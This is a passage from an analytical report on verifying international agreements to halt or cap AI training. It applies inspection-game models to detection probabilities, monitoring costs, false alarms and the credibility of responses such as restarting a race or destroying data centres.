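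Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise for the value of winning. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might set it at 2 to 10, and one content with what it has would set it near 1. They support the 10 per cent figure with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and Aarne and Petrie expect the risk to be higher if countries don't coordinate.

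In the model, detection lowers P(W|D), the defector's chance of winning. If the rival notices at once, both sides start racing together and that chance is about 0.5. If an undetected defector always wins and a detected one wins half the time, P(W|D) is 1 − q/2, where q is the probability of detection. This falls below 0.74 when q exceeds 52 per cent. The earlier formula gives the same answer with C = 1, T = 1.35 and R = 0.675.

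This figure is very sensitive to the inputs. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the required probability rises from 52 to 89 per cent. If winning is still worth 1.5 but the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent instead of 10, the required probability falls to 33 per cent.

Cooperation is stable whatever the defector's odds of victory if P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), not 1/U(W) as Aarne and Petrie write. A defector's best case is certain victory, where P(W|D) equals 1. Their inequality then becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to the corrected threshold.

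| Value of winning, U(W) | Threshold as stated, 1/U(W) | Threshold that follows, 1 − 1/U(W) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |

The stated version implies that the more a government wants to win, the less risk is needed to deter it, which is backwards. The error matters most for governments that value winning highly. If winning is worth 5 and the risk is 30 per cent, the agreement is stable under the stated rule, but a government certain of winning would expect 3.5 from defecting and 1 from complying. The error doesn't affect the limit of 0.74, which comes from the inequality itself.

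Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model makes agreements look somewhat too stable. A state would probably rather lose to a rival than die in a catastrophe, so losing should be worth more than 0. If it were worth 0.3, for example, the limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. A defector with a big lead could also use some of it to be more careful, which would lower P(doom) and make defection more attractive.

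Aarne and Petrie also compare two uses of the special chips, which could either report what they are running or block forbidden work. Blocking can stop most violations but make a successful one more valuable. If one state secretly learned how to remove the restriction, its rivals would still have locked chips when the race began, and its odds of winning would be higher. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable.

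### Penalties, hiding costs and false alarms

Researchers have long used the same inequality to study nuclear inspections. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) assigns a state a payoff of 0 for compliance, d for an undetected violation and −b for a detected one. Inspections deter a violation if the probability of detection is above d / (b + d), which is the earlier formula with C = 0, T = d and R = −b.

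Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket if the chance of inspection is at least the fare divided by the fine. With a hypothetical fare of 3 euros and fine of 60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough. The inequality for AI has so far included no fine, so a cheater who is caught loses the benefits of the agreement but faces no penalty beyond the race.

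Let F be a penalty that a detected cheater suffers on top of the race, and let H be the cost of hiding the project, which the cheater pays whether or not anyone finds it. The condition becomes

q ≥ (T − C − H) / (T − R + F)

The table applies it to Gan's payoffs. The values of F and H are illustrative.

| Penalty (F) | Hiding cost (H) | Required detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32% |
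| 1 | 0 | 22% |
| 5 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 0 | 0.7 or more | None |

A penalty works only if somebody detects the violation, so no penalty can reduce the required detection probability to zero, but a high enough cost of hiding can. Inspections that find nothing may still deter cheating, because they force a cheater to build underground, split the work between small sites and make do with few staff.

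MIRI's technical governance team expects leaders who fear superintelligence to enforce an agreement with penalties that range from economic sanctions to the destruction of AI infrastructure. Destroying the data centres would also end the project, which might leave the cheater worse off than in a race. But a penalty deters a government only if it believes the penalty would be imposed, and states are very reluctant to specify in advance how they would punish a violation, according to an IAEA account of nuclear safeguards from the early 1980s. An assessor should therefore multiply the penalty, F, by the chance that anyone would impose it.

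Deterring a small violation can take better detection than deterring a breakout, because the response is milder. Suppose a party exceeds a cap slightly and T is 2.6, only 0.1 above C. If discovery led to a full race, a detection probability of 6 per cent would be enough to deter the violation. But few governments would abandon an agreement over so little. If the rival just matches the excess, leaving the violator with a payoff of 2.4, the required probability is 0.1 / 0.2, or 50 per cent.

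False alarms also raise the detection probability needed to deter cheating, because they make compliance less rewarding. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant party and the agreement collapses into a race. With Gan's payoffs, compliance is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the required probability rises from 32 to 39 per cent. Heavy penalties make false accusations more damaging. With a penalty of 5, the same risk would reduce the value of compliance to 1.85, and a government might reasonably hesitate to sign.

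In Avenhaus's model, occasional false alarms also discourage inspection, because inspecting a compliant state produces nothing else. But if the inspector stops, the state does better by cheating. Avenhaus shows that compliance becomes stable again if the inspector announces a procedure in advance and credibly commits to it. The same reasoning favors writing an inspection schedule into the text of an AI agreement, so that nobody can relax it after a few uneventful years.

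### Mistaken beliefs about the payoffs

A potential cheater's decision depends on the payoffs and probabilities it believes in. According to the IAEA account, the agency could increase its inspections but could not know how a state perceived the risk of detection. If inspectors would detect 50 per cent of violations but a government thinks they would detect 20 per cent, Gan's payoffs imply that it will cheat. Revealing how the inspections work might correct that belief, but it could also help the government evade them.

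Governments may also disagree about the dangers of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the game two states are playing depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. If both think it would be bad enough, neither has anything to gain from racing. If they think it would be less severe, they would like to pause together but have to trust each other. If they think it would be milder still, each races for fear that the other will overtake it.

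Suppose inspectors plan for a rival that sees a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe in a secret advance, as in Gan's example, and build a system with a detection probability of 35 per cent. If the rival's leaders think the risk is only 10 per cent, T is 3.7 for them and deterrence requires a detection probability of 44 per cent. The system would then fail to deter them, even though its designers would think it adequate.

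A detection probability set for an average rival may be too low to deter the actual one. Suppose C is 2.5, R is 1.0, and T is equally likely to be 3.0 or 5.0. The average T is 4.0, which requires a detection probability of 50 per cent. But deterring a government whose T is 5.0 requires 62.5 per cent, so a system built for the average has an even chance of failing. A cautious assessor should use the highest plausible T for the rival and the lowest plausible C.

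### Deterrence and assurance

A detection probability high enough to deter cheating can still be too low to stop most attempts. At Gan's threshold of 32 per cent, a government that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The threshold only makes cheating no better than complying, and only for a government that has these payoffs and acts on them.

The IAEA account describes the main purpose of safeguards as assuring other countries that a state is keeping its commitments, and calls deterrence a subsidiary purpose. The agency aimed for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent in its accounting of nuclear material, but had no method for calculating the overall probability once cameras and seals were included. For AI, keeping the chance of a successful breakout below 10 per cent would require a similar detection probability, almost three times what deterrence requires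 in Gan's example.

How much assurance a government needs depends on S, its payoff if it complies while its rival advances. S doesn't appear in the deterrence inequality, because a potential cheater doesn't care how badly its victim fares. The victim does. Let a be the probability that the rival will cheat whatever the inspectors do. Staying in the agreement is then worth

(1 − a)C + a[(1 − q)S + qR]

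and leaving it is worth R. With Gan's S of 0.6 and a detection probability of 32 per cent, staying is better as long as a is below 85 per cent. Being left behind is barely worse than racing in that example, so the government can tolerate a lot of suspicion. If S were −5, because the rival's victory would be a disaster, the government should leave once a exceeds 27 per cent. Raising detection to 90 per cent would increase that limit to 71 per cent. Better inspections can keep an honest party in an agreement long after they have stopped making a difference to a rational cheater.

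If neither side wants to cheat on a compliant rival, inspections only have to assure each side that the other is complying. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum construct such a case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In their payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each country (C), racing alone is worth 3 (T), and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Since T is below C, the deterrence inequality holds even if the detection probability is zero. But a country that wrongly suspects its rival of racing may still race to avoid the 0, and evidence of compliance could prevent this.

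Daley recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. If each inspection had a hypothetical 10 per cent chance of exposing a secret testing programme, three inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of exposing it and seven would have a 52 per cent chance. The four extra inspections could determine whether a violation was worth attempting, but neither number would reassure a government that needed to detect every violation.

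Successful deterrence may also change how a determined government breaks an agreement. According to the IAEA account, the risk of detection should be high enough that a state that has decided to acquire nuclear weapons would prefer another route over secret diversion, such as withdrawing from the treaty with three months' notice. Under an AI agreement, a government deterred from covert training might openly rush to train instead. Its rivals would know almost at once, and q would then depend on whether they could respond in time.

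## Turning that probability into monitoring the parties will pay for

Inspectors control the detection probability only indirectly, by hiring staff, visiting sites and checking records, each of which affects how soon they are likely to find a violation. An assessor therefore has to convert the required probability into an amount of monitoring, then ask whether both governments would accept its cost and the exposure that comes with it.

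### A small inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party keeps a rule that it has reason to break. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces these models to Melvin Dresher in 1962 and Harold Kuhn in 1963, who had US-Soviet arms agreements in mind.

In a simple version, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the party decides whether to violate, each without knowing the other's choice. If there is a violation, an inspection always exposes it. In each cell below, the first number is the inspector's payoff, which is invented, and the second is the party's, which comes from Gan's example.

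| | Party complies | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −1, 2.5 | −4, 1.0 |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | 0, 2.5 | −10, 3.2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the party always complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting. The party would then violate, the inspector would start inspecting, and the party would go back to complying. The only stable outcome is for each to choose at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

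Let p be the chance of an inspection. The party is indifferent between complying and violating when 2.5 = 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), which gives p = 32 per cent, the required detection probability found earlier. Let v be the chance of a violation. The inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when −1(1 − v) − 4v = −10v, which gives v = 1/7. So the inspector inspects as often as deterrence requires, and the party still violates one time in seven.

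The violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. A heavier penalty for cheating would let the inspector inspect less often, but the party would violate just as often. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate.

Michael Maschler's solution, from 1966, was the binding announcement that Avenhaus later applied to false alarms. If the inspector commits publicly to an inspection rate of 33 per cent, violating is worth 2.47 to the party and complying is worth 2.5, so the party complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 1.43 to 0.33. The inspector would still prefer to skip the inspections, since the party is complying, but the commitment rules that out. Without it, the party knows that the inspector is free to skip them.

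Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir conclude in *Inspection games* (2002) that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspections. The inspector announces the odds of an inspection but keeps the dates secret. If a public random draw decided when to inspect, both sides could check the odds. Maschler pictured this draw as a roulette wheel.

Inspections that deter cheating can look like a waste of money. According to Avenhaus, Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that the fines ticket inspectors collected covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. If every passenger had bought a ticket, they would have collected nothing. A legislature that judged AI inspectors by the number of violations they found would be inclined to cut the budgets of those who deterred cheating best.

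Dresher's own game gives the inspector a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in two months, and a successful violation is worth 1 to the violator and a detected one −1. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first month with probability 1/3. Violating in the first month is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting is worth the same, because there is a 1/3 chance that the inspection has already been used and a violation in the second month would go undetected.

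Commitment does not remove this weakness. Von Stengel showed in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) that the party complies while any inspections remain and violates once they have run out. Khrushchev's 1963 offer of three inspections a year would have had this problem. If the inspections fell in three months chosen at random, there would be a 38 per cent chance that all three were over by the end of September. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency and use public random draws, so that inspections never run out.

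### Why the halt can need less monitoring

The monitoring rate, m, is the expected number of findings per month against an ongoing violation. A rate of 0.05 means roughly one chance in twenty of discovering the violation in any month. If the chance is the same every month, the probability of finding the violation within a response window of w months is

q = 1 − e^(−mw)

Gan combines this with the break-even condition for deterrence. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

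m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

The Greek letter ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is. A greater temptation calls for more monitoring, and a longer window for less.

The table applies the formula to the illustrative halt and cap from the previous section, with C at 2.5 and R at 1.0. The windows are also invented.

| | Halt | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from a successful breakout (T) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
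| Required detection probability | 50% | 25% |
| ξ | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| Response window | 18 months | 5 months |
| Required monitoring rate | 0.039 a month | 0.058 a month |
| Average time to a finding | 26 months | 17 months |

The halt needs twice the cap's detection probability but only two thirds of its monitoring rate, because inspectors have more than three times as long to find the violation. If the halt's window were shorter than about 12 months (0.693 divided by the cap's rate of 0.058), the halt would need the higher monitoring rate.

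Earlier estimates of catch-up time fall on both sides of that line. A halt that freezes the stock of chips had a window of about 15 months, which requires a rate of 0.046. A halt that lets chip production continue started with a 12-month window, the same as the cap's, but after two years the window had fallen to 5.7 months, which requires a rate of 0.12. A cap's window can shrink too. If it fell to the two weeks Davidson calculates for an intelligence explosion in 2033, the cap would require a rate of about 0.6.

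A government that wants assurance as well as deterrence needs much more monitoring. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10 per cent, the rate has to be at least 2.3 / w, which is 0.13 a month for the halt and 0.46 for the cap. This formula does not depend on the temptation to cheat, so the agreement with the longer window always needs the lower rate.

The formula favours the halt by assuming that every hidden project has some chance of discovery each month, so inspectors will find it given enough time. Some projects may be hidden so well that the available monitoring would never find them, however long the window. Suppose 40 per cent of projects are like this, and a government planning to cheat doesn't know whether its own is among them. The halt then needs a rate of 0.100 against the remaining projects and the cap 0.108, so the halt's advantage almost disappears. If half of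 all projects were impossible to find, no amount of monitoring could reach the 50 per cent chance of detection that the halt requires, while the cap would need a rate of 0.14.

### What the parties will pay

In Gan's game, each government pays for monitoring in advance, and the cost is proportional to the monitoring rate. A rate of m costs 27m, in the same units as the other payoffs. A government will join only if the agreement is still worth at least as much as a race after this expense:

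C − 27m ≥ R, or m ≤ (C − R) / 27

With C at 2.5 and R at 1.0, neither government will pay for a rate above 0.056 a month. Gan's breakout payoff of 3.2 gives a ξ of 0.383, so deterrence is affordable only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

In Gan's main example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

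| Months into the pause | Response window | Required monitoring rate | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

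If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the agreement would hold through month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause would end on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the critical window would be 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the agreement could never start. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would hold only through month 10.9. If the stock of chips were frozen, the window would stop shrinking and this particular end date would disappear.

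The matched safety research described earlier, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, moves the date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. It reduces the temptation to cheat. It also increases what each government will pay for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspecting the safety programme adds to monitoring costs, but the agreement still lasts longer than it would without the research if those costs rise by less than 27 per cent.

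We can also apply the ceiling to the halt and the cap. The table uses Gan's cost of 27 and the same invented windows of 18 months for each halt and 5 months for the cap.

| Agreement | Required rate | Highest rate a party will pay for | Shortest affordable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap (C = 2.5) | 0.058 | 0.056 | 5.2 months |
| Halt, compliance worth the same (C = 2.5) | 0.039 | 0.056 | 12.5 months |
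| Halt, compliance worth more (C = 3.0) | 0.023 | 0.074 | 5.5 months |
| Halt, compliance worth less (C = 2.0) | 0.061 | 0.037 | 29.7 months |

The cap narrowly fails, but would pass if its window were about a week longer. The halt's result depends heavily on C, because a government that values the halt more is less tempted to cheat and willing to spend more on inspectors. A government that regards the halt as a sacrifice would need a window of two and a half years.

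These dates and ceilings depend on the figure of 27. Gan has no evidence for it, and it is probably too high if it represents only money. On the first day of the pause, monitoring costs each country 0.86, more than the 0.8 Gan assumes it would spend on developing AI in a race, though inspecting data centres should cost far less than building and running them. At a tenth of Gan's figure, the critical window would be about three weeks.

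In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman treat the budget for monitoring as typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. They think governments refuse inspections for a reason other than the expense.

### When openness is dangerous

Inspections that reveal whether a state is cheating also reveal other things about it. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons learns how the base is laid out and how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.

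Without this trade-off, the two sides in their model can always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They can open up until detection is likely enough, and it never has to be certain. On this view, a large T is an obstacle only because it requires more openness than a state can safely allow.

Some agreements avoid the problem because each side can monitor the other from outside. Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits covered the construction of large warships, which governments could verify by espionage. In Coe and Vaynman's contrasting example, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone that the programmes were over.

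The trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity closely resembles ordinary civilian work and when the same site holds other secrets. Both can be true of AI data centres. The same chips train models and serve customers, and a building that holds a company's best model may also run work for an intelligence agency. Private ownership and a free press make inspection less risky because outsiders already know more, so inspections could be easier for the United States to accept than for China.

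Coe and Vaynman, like Wiesner, expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, which favours a cap over a halt. But inspections under a halt may reveal less, because inspectors don't have to judge anyone's algorithms, as Plan A's auditors do. Plan A's publication rule also reduces the danger from inspections, by leaving inspectors fewer secrets to steal.

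Nuclear inspectors already work under rules that limit what they can learn. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes hosts who escort inspectors throughout their visits, examine their equipment when it arrives, cover missile warheads, and bar cameras from transmitting live pictures. Such precautions can delay a finding. If inspectors collected recordings only every three months, the response window could shrink by up to three months. Losing the full three months would raise the halt's required rate from 0.039 to 0.046 and the cap's from 0.058 to 0.144. An agreement with a short response window therefore can't allow many of these precautions.

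### Measuring amounts and telling uses apart

A cap requires inspectors to measure a country's training compute and compare it with the limit. Suppose they do this once a month, their typical error (one standard deviation) is 10 per cent of the limit, and they raise an alarm at any reading above 120 per cent of the limit.

| True amount, as a share of the limit | Chance of an alarm each month | Chance of at least one alarm in five months |
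|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 11% |
| 110% | 16% | 58% |
| 130% | 84% | Almost certain |

The violations that escape notice are small, and small violations gain the least. Repeated measurement helps expose a steady excess, but only if the errors vary from month to month, because a meter that always reads low will miss the same excess every time.

A halt that still permits inference poses a different problem, because inspectors have to tell whether the legal chips in data centres are serving users or training a model. If they mistake a training run for inference, they miss the whole run, however large it is. A cap on training compute has the same problem, because inspectors must know which chip-hours to count, and only a cap on the number of chips avoids it.

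In the approach described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The lower the limit on training runs, the more of the site's activity inspectors have to account for. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents provides 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. At the conversion rate used earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, takes about 10,000 chip-days, so inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the site's activity. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would take about a million chip-days, and inspectors would have to account for only two thirds.

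This makes a halt much harder to verify than a cap if large inference data centres stay open. Verifying a halt gets easier if the agreement also removes most of the chips, because there is less activity to explain.

Inspectors could check the register by rerunning some of the declared work and comparing the results, but they would need a computing facility that both sides trusted with their secrets. They could also look for outward signs of training, such as power consumption, but *Mechanisms* describes this as difficult when a government is trying to deceive them. It describes limits on data connections as more promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send text to users but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. Most of the methods it reviews would need years of research before use. More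 physical access can often make up for missing technology, but it again raises the problem of security.

Even an accurate test would produce many false alarms, because nearly all the work it examined would be legal. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 jobs a month, one of which is forbidden. If the test catches 90 per cent of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legal ones, it would flag about 100 legal jobs and probably the forbidden one. Inspectors would have to look more closely at every flagged job before accusing anyone.

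### The price of a false alarm

The International Atomic Energy Agency's stated aim is to deter violations "by the risk of early detection" (quoted in Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020, *Inspection Games over Time*). A system that raises alarms more readily will detect violations earlier, but it will also raise more false alarms against compliant parties. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspectors who cannot avoid false alarms and who announce their procedure in advance. Under their assumptions, if early detection matters, the procedure can be judged by two averages alone: the time until an alarm when the party is complying, and the time until an alarm when it is cheating.

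Gan's model leaves out false alarms, which could change its results a good deal. If a monitoring system raises one false alarm every ten years on average, a compliant party has a 26 per cent chance of facing at least one during a 36-month pause. If every false alarm led to a race, C would fall from 2.5 to about 2.1.

| | Without false alarms | One false alarm every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate required for the halt | 0.039 | 0.055 |
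| Rate required for the cap | 0.058 | 0.118 |
| Highest rate a party will pay for, at Gan's cost | 0.056 | 0.041 |

Neither agreement is affordable any longer. False alarms affect the cap more because they add the same amount to ξ under both agreements, but under the cap that amount is spread over a shorter window.

Governments can avoid most of this harm by investigating an alarm before acting on it. If follow-up inspections cleared nine false alarms out of ten, the halt would need a rate of only 0.040. But a month of investigation uses up a fifth of a five-month window, compared with only an eighteenth of an 18-month one.

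### How much detection is achievable

We have little evidence about what detection rates inspectors could achieve in practice. Epoch AI's central guess that investigators detect a quarter of chip smuggling gives some idea of what a government can do without inspectors on the ground. But that figure is a share of chips, and many of the detected chips had already reached their buyers.

A member of the AI Futures Project estimated that a hidden project under Plan A would have around a 10 per cent chance of building AI that surpasses human experts in every field before 2040 without being discovered. The hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal.

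The 10 per cent combines the chance that inspectors miss the project with the chance that it finishes in time, so it does not give a monitoring rate directly. If the project were certain to finish but needed the full eleven years from 2029, the estimate would imply about 0.017 findings a month, less than half the rate the illustrative halt requires. Most of the protection would come from the project's slowness, because even mediocre inspectors would have eleven years to find it. A project that could finish in 18 months would have a 73 per cent chance of escaping the same inspectors.

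*Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain substantially uncertain. They also think a covert project succeeding in secret is the less likely way for Plan A to fail. The member who gave the 10 per cent estimate also gave about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040.

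## Checking that a detected violation would be answered in time

The required detection probability is based on the assumption that a government that discovers a violation will respond. The strategist Fred Iklé questioned this assumption in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), arguing that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), he wrote that even near-certain detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

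### Restoring the balance or punishing the cheater

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's distinction between restorative and punitive military responses. Restorative measures put the injured side back where it would have been without the agreement. Iklé expected them to deter little, because the cheater could think "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off in the long run, for example by provoking a sustained military build-up. They require what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured side, which has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

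In the payoffs used here, a restorative response leaves the cheater with R, the value of an open race, and a punitive response subtracts a further penalty. Iklé's "tails we're even" is exactly true only if the agreement was worth no more than a race. C then equals R, and the required detection probability, (T − C) / (T − R), is 100 per cent. With Gan's payoffs, a race leaves the cheater 1.5 worse off than compliance, so a restorative response alone can deter cheating at a detection probability of 32 per cent.

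The 32 per cent is the combined chance that inspectors find the violation in time and that the injured government then acts. If the government might not act, inspectors have to find a larger share of violations to compensate. The table keeps Gan's payoffs and the 12-month response window that applies on the first day of the pause.

| Chance that the injured side acts | Detection probability needed | Monitoring rate needed |
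|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 0.032 a month |
| 80% | 40% | 0.042 |
| 65% | 49% | 0.056 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.084 |
| 30% | More than 100% | Impossible |

Neither government in Gan's example will pay for a rate above 0.056. The agreement therefore fails on its first day, however good the inspectors are, if the chance of a response is below about 65 per cent.

### What a government could do, and how soon

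The injured side could resume its own training, impose sanctions, or disable or destroy the cheater's data centres. The times below are rough judgements.

| Response | Time before it takes effect | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming training | Days if legal training never stopped; months if chips and staff have to be reassembled | The injured side may fear a race more than the violation |
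| Sanctions | Days to announce, months or years to hurt | The cheater may finish first, or accept the loss |
| Withholding codes that the cheater's chips need | As soon as the last code expires | The cheater may have disabled the mechanism |
| Sabotaging or attacking data centres | Hours to weeks, depending on preparation | War, or the cheater may already have copied its models elsewhere |

Sanctions are the least suited to a short window. Iklé thought they would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also expected the injured government to tire of them, because it would value other policies more than punishing something already done. Roberts adds that cheating may not produce a coalition willing to enforce the treaty if it doesn't endanger other members. This probably applies to a company that slightly exceeds a compute cap, but not to a secret attempt at superintelligence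 if other governments believe the evidence.

### When restarting is worth it

Gan works out when an injured government would really resume training. After a violation comes to light, it can restart, which gives it R, or keep waiting, which gives it S. Restarting recovers a share of control over the outcome, but it costs money and adds to the danger. The threat is credible if

(1 − p₂) × χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

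Here p₁ is the risk of catastrophe when one country advances, and p₂ is the risk when both do. Z is the value of sole control, and χ (chi) is the country's expected share of Z in a race. c − d is the extra cost of developing AI instead of pausing, and Y is the value of survival apart from any control.

In Gan's main example, the left side is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the right side is 0.6 in extra cost plus 0.2 in extra danger, or 0.8. The left side is larger, so the government restarts. The 0.4 difference is the gap between R (1.0) and S (0.6) in the earlier payoff table.

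Restarting also takes time, which comes out of the response window.

| Time needed to restart | Agreement lasts until | If monitoring costs half as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 | Month 31.8 |
| One month | Month 14.8 | Month 30.6 |
| Two months | Month 10.9 | Month 25.4 |

At the baseline cost, the follower's catch-up time shrinks by only about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause. Each extra month needed to respond therefore means ending the agreement about four months earlier. Governments could gain a lot by rehearsing a restart, or by keeping some staff and data centres ready for one.

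### Why greater fear weakens the threat to race

A government that signs a training halt because it fears more capable AI may be too afraid to resume training when its rival cheats. The table raises the risk of catastrophe in a race and keeps Gan's other values, including a 20 per cent risk when only one side advances.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Value of restarting (R) | Value of waiting (S) | Would the injured side restart? | Required detection probability, if it would |
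|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes | 32% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes, narrowly | 28% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | No | 25% |
| 80% | −0.2 | 0.6 | No | 21% |

A more dangerous race is also worse for the cheater, so the detection probability needed to deter cheating falls as the risk rises. But once the risk passes about 53 per cent, the injured side prefers to wait, so the cheater can expect T even if inspectors find the project on its first day.

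Gan finds the same problem using risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather wait than restart in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters one. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the follower can catch up so quickly that the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. At the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation can therefore be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

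Making a race less dangerous doesn't solve the problem either. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat to race is credible from the first day, but each government gains less by avoiding one. Cooperation then lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose the payoffs behind these dates for illustration, so the general pattern is more reliable than the specific months. An agreement that relies on the threat to race works only if governments are worried enough to pay for inspections but not so worried that they would never race.

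The fear does less harm if both sides share it. In Gan's example, a government that puts the risk of a secret advance above 34 per cent has no reason to cheat, however its rival would respond. But if one government thinks a race would probably kill everyone and its rival puts the risk of a secret advance at 20 per cent, the rival gains 0.7 by cheating and expects no response.

The injured side may also be able to restart on a small scale, an option missing from Gan's game, where restarting always means a full race. In the main example, less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute is enough to stay ahead of the follower. Using that much would add little to the danger the cheater has already created, so even a frightened government might do it. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument for Plan A in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that governments can adjust the speed of the legal projects to keep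 them ahead of any covert one. A small effort wouldn't be enough if the two sides were nearly equal.

### The threat to destroy data centres

Plan A relies on a different threat, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China would each be able to destroy the data centres the other builds after the deal begins. If the deal collapsed, both would return to roughly the computing capacity they had before it, and neither could use years of new construction to race faster.

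Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and would use both. New chips could require a regular code from the rival country and stop working if the codes stopped. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, within easy reach of the other's forces. If troops came to seize a site, the people inside would presumably destroy the chips themselves. Kokotajlo chose foreign sites to make the destruction relatively bloodless, since missiles landing in northern Virginia could easily start a world war. (He isn't committed to these two countries, and expects some governments to want the influence that hosting would give them.)

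In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a related form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. Rivals could secretly degrade its training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. The three argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

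MAIM is meant to stop a dangerous project early, and a government could carry it out without losing its own data centres, unless the victim retaliated. Under Plan A, a government that destroys its rival's compute has to assume it will lose its own. Neither threat works well directly against covert training. Smuggled chips at a hidden site would not contain a rival's code, and saboteurs would have to find the site before they could damage it. A government could still threaten the cheater's declared data centres as punishment, but the hidden project would keep running.

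Fear makes a threat to destroy compute more credible and a threat to race less credible. Suppose that destruction stops both sides and leaves each with the value of compliance, 2.5, minus the value of the compute it has lost. If a race carries a 40 per cent risk, the injured side's best alternative is to race, worth 1.0, so it would accept a loss of up to 1.5. If the risk is 80 per cent in a race and 60 per cent in a secret advance, its best alternative is to wait, worth 0.2, so it would accept a loss of up to 2.3. The assumption about destruction makes the threat look more credible than it is, because a cheater that has saved its models elsewhere would not return to its old position.

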